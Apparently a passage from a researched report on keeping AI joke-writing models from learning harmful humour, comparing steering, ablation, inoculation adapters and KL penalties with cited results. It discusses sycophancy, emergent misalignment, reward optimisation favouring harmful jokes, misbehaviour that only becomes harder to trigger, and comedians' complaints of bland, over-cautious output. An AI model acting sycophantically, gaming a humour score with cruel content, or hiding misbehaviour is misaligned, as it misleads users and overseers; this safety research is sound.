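This vector is a direction in the model's activations (its internal numbers) that corresponds to the trait. During fine-tuning, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer. Lambert explains that the model can then fit the examples without shifting in that direction itself. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends.

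*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of steering on three models trained to be sycophantic or to hallucinate (invent facts). Without steering, the trained models scored between 89 and 100 per cent for the trait they had learned. The strongest steering reduced sycophancy to 28, 60 and 76 per cent in the three models, and hallucination to 70, 77 and 95 per cent. General knowledge and coherence stayed about the same.

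Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests from 61–91 per cent to 4–22 per cent. But steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe prompts on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may not be reliable. A developer who steered a model away from cruelty would still need to check for other kinds of harm.

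Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. Suppose the model represents a joke as two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first measures cruelty. Ablation would change them to 0 and 4 throughout training, so the model would have to use other features to fit the examples. Real models use thousands of numbers, and a concept may correspond to several directions.

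Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered better trade-offs between the two than concept ablation. The team's own method, the inoculation adapter, did better still, though the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait, attached it while the model learned the main task, then removed it.

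In one set-up that is particularly relevant to offensive jokes, the training answers contained hate speech in capital letters, and the model was supposed to learn only the capitals. Inoculation prompting failed because the safety-trained model refused to write hate speech even when instructed to. The adapter succeeded because it did not depend on the model following an instruction. But humour could be harder to separate from offensive content than capitals were from hate speech, because a stereotype may be part of what makes a joke funny.

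None of these tests of inoculation, steering or ablation trained a model to write jokes.

### Limiting optimisation pressure

A stronger KL penalty, fewer training steps or a smaller N limits both the rise in harm and the gain in humour. The table shows both for the worked example in which harmful jokes score 0.5 higher.

| Optimisation | Rise in average score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.03 | 15.5% |
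| β = 2 | 2.07 | 23.2% |
| β = 4 | 4.18 | 45.1% |
| Best of 5 | about 1.2 | about 16% |
| Best of 50 | about 2.3 | about 24% |

Reducing β from 2 to 1 cuts the added harm from 13.2 to 5.5 percentage points, but also halves the gain in score. An accurate harm penalty at β = 2 would remove all the added harm and keep nearly all the gain.

Limiting optimisation pressure works better when the harm comes from rare jokes with very high scores. In the example where harmful jokes score slightly lower on average but their scores vary more, reducing β from 4 to 2 cuts the harm rate from 62.8 to 15.2 per cent.

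No published experiment appears to have measured both harm and funniness at several levels of optimisation for a humour score. The nearest evidence comes from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, then tested whether the models also misbehaved on general questions.

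A KL penalty effectively prevented the spread, but models trained with it did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required them to depart from their usual behaviour. The penalty could also hinder learning an unfamiliar style of comedy. Its protection may be short-lived, since Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty let the misbehaviour spread again.

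The penalty also stopped models from learning the narrow harmful behaviour itself. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, because a company that lets customers fine-tune its models may want to allow some narrow tasks of this kind. It would be an advantage for a developer worried about harmful jokes.

A developer could instead apply the KL penalty only to text unrelated to the task. Riché and colleagues found that this version had the worst overall results of the existing methods they compared, even with the best of three penalty strengths for each set-up. In their tests, the useful trait had to carry over to other kinds of text, and the penalty discouraged that too. A joke-writing model has less need to be funny outside its jokes, so the penalty might reduce its usefulness less. But it would protect only the model's other conversations, leaving the jokes as harmful as before.

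Kaczér and colleagues had the best overall results when they mixed selected harmless examples into the training data. They picked answers that were much more likely under a well-behaved model than under models they had trained to misbehave. Many of these were refusals, which they removed because training on them made the model's answers less coherent. Randomly chosen examples were less effective.

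This method allowed models to learn both harmless tasks and narrow harmful ones, so it would probably not make cruel jokes kinder. Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest testing any such mixture with prompts that resemble the harmful examples, in case the misbehaviour has only become harder to trigger.

Steering and inoculation were also effective against the spread in Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, though inoculation worked less well in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 32-billion-parameter one. But in reinforcement learning, which humour training often uses, adding an evil trait could prevent the model from learning the task at all.

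### What comedians lose

Safeguards can also make a model less useful for comedy. In *A robot walks into a bar* (Mirowski and colleagues, 2024), comedians complained that safety-trained models wrote bland material and suppressed minority viewpoints. *CleanComedy* summarises the study more favourably, saying it found that models can help comedians within certain limits.

*CleanComedy*'s own filters can cause such suppression. Deleting every joke in the groups about religion, nations or disabilities removes prejudiced jokes, but also any that people tell about their own religion, nationality or disability. Toxicity classifiers can add to the problem because they tend to flag swear words and insults regardless of the speaker's tone or intention.

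Average ratings don't suggest that safer jokes have to be less funny. In the *CleanComedy* ratings, GPT-4o's English jokes scored about as well as the filtered human-written jokes, and raters found fewer of them inappropriate. But these models differ in much more than their safety training, and a comedian may need a more distinctive joke than one that volunteers rate 3 out of 5.

No newer study appears to have asked comedians to compare the same model with and without a safeguard. Such a study would need to include comedians from the groups the safeguard is meant to protect. It should also count separately how often the model mocks a group and how often it avoids mentioning the group, because a safeguard that reduced both mockery and mentions of the group would look successful on a test for stereotypes.
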